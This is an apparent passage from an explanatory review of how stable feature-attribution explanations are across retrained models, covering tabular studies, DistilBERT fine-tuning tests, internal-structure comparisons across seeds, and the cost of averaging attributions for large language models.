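The freight study also gives good evidence that the rankings reflected what the models used. Balfaqih and Arief replaced each model's top five features with random values from the training data. This changed the predicted probability by 19.3 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 points for five randomly chosen features. The Shapley ranking beat all 20 random orders for every model in each of the 20 explained runs. So when two networks had different top fives, each list still contained features that mattered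 to its own network, though the test doesn't check the order within the list.

#### Football

Tsai and colleagues trained random forests and neural networks on matches from five European leagues, using five random seeds. The forests' feature rankings were more stable across seeds than the networks'. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate, so poor network accuracy can't explain the difference. They then used the same models, without retraining, to compute feature weights on 17 matches played by a university team. The forests' rankings still agreed almost perfectly across seeds, but the networks' rankings hardly agreed.

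They interpret the drop as a sign that university football has no settled structure. That can't be the whole explanation, because the forests remained stable on the same matches. Extrapolation is a more likely cause. A forest's output stays constant once a feature passes the outermost threshold, while a network's output keeps rising or falling, and the training data doesn't make different networks do so in the same way. The random seed also changed the background rows used for the networks' Shapley values, which probably added some noise.

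### When resampling matters more than retraining

The fixed-network test on the tumour data doesn't show how much sampling matters on other datasets. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how much retraining and new background rows changed the attributions for single predictions. They used KernelSHAP with 100 background rows for both trees and networks. Retraining generally had the larger effect on datasets of 392 and 988 rows, but new background rows had the larger effect on two datasets of about 45,000 rows.

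The largest reported problem was in a network trained on one of the larger datasets, which covers borrowers. Two explanations of the same prediction by the same network had different top features in 43% of comparisons. For the tumour data, it makes sense that retraining changed the global weights more than sampling error did, because the dataset has only 569 rows and averaging over many rows cancels some of the sampling error. For a refusal letter based on a network trained on many loans, the lender should check the sampling error first.

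Comparing only the sizes of weights can also hide changes in their signs. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a deep network trained repeatedly on gene data with different seeds. In a small minority of runs, the Shapley values had nearly the opposite signs, and the most opposed pair had a cosine similarity of −0.958, where −1 means exactly opposite. Those two sets of values are almost the same without their signs, so a flip rate based on absolute values would miss the reversal. A boosted ensemble trained on the same data gave one consistent explanation across seeds.

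### Retraining language models

Caraker and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small language model. They fine-tuned it five times with different seeds on 2,000 sentences labelled as positive or negative, then ranked the tokens in test sentences by how much attention each received. The flip rate was above 10% for 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs, including "not" and "bad". With only five models, a pair exceeds that threshold if one model orders it differently from the other four. Across whole sentences, the models' token rankings had an average correlation of 0.956. Training for three times as long did not change the share of unstable pairs.

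In a second test, Caraker and colleagues added random noise to the attention weights of ten copies of the model, and 88% of the pairs became unstable. They treat these copies as a sample of the full Rashomon set, but noise can make a model worse, and the copies belong in that set only if they still predict well. The fine-tuned models in the first test all started from the same pretrained weights, so they probably differ less than models trained from scratch would. Both tests measure attention rather than attributions, and Caraker and colleagues call the results preliminary.

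*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives a more stable example. It uses integrated gradients to find which token gained the most weight when a language model was fine-tuned, and the word "mild" came first with all three seeds. This is a single result about the effect of fine-tuning, not about the full ranking for one model.

Other studies compare the insides of retrained language models:

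- *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) finds very similar large-scale structure in four small models trained with different seeds, along with some unexplained differences.
- *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) concludes that models with different seeds learn the same internal features, but represent them in rotated directions. The evidence comes from toy models and Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters.
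- *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns that internal circuits found in one model may not reappear after retraining.

These results don't show whether input attributions are stable. Two models that differed only by a rotation of their internal features would compute the same function, so their gradients and Shapley values would be identical. Real models match only approximately, so two models with similar internal structures could still respond differently to a particular word.

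### From small networks to large ones

The tabular studies show that networks can keep their accuracy while their use of the inputs changes. Redundant inputs, the basic cause, also occur in text, where several words often point to the same answer. But the flip rates probably don't apply to large language models. These models train on far more data, which tends to make attributions more stable, and people usually adapt them from shared pretrained weights instead of starting again. It is also unclear whether bigger networks are less stable. Caraker and colleagues suggest that more parameters allow more near-equal solutions, but the least stable network in the freight study was apparently the smallest. Hwang and colleagues found that networks often varied more than trees, but caution that this doesn't show an effect of parameter count.

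Averaging attributions over retrained networks is feasible for small tabular models, although explaining their predictions can take more computing time than training them. For one loan dataset, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions of one model. Doing this for 25 networks would take about 25 days.

For large language models, the main obstacle is retraining. Very few developers could afford to pretrain the same large model 25 times to explain it, and outsiders can't do it at all. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that most models have no released versions trained with other seeds, and names the Pythia and OLMo 2 models as options for researchers. Repeating only the fine-tuning is much cheaper, but it leaves out the variation from pretraining.

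*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes building the explanation into the model instead. Training fixes in advance which concepts the model can use and how to compute their contributions. This makes explanations from different training runs easier to compare, but two runs could still give the same concept different weights.

A company that uses one large model can still average repeated explanations of it, with new background data or new random samples each time. This reduces the sampling error without retraining, and the result describes the model the company uses. When the developer replaces the model, the company has to compute the attributions again.
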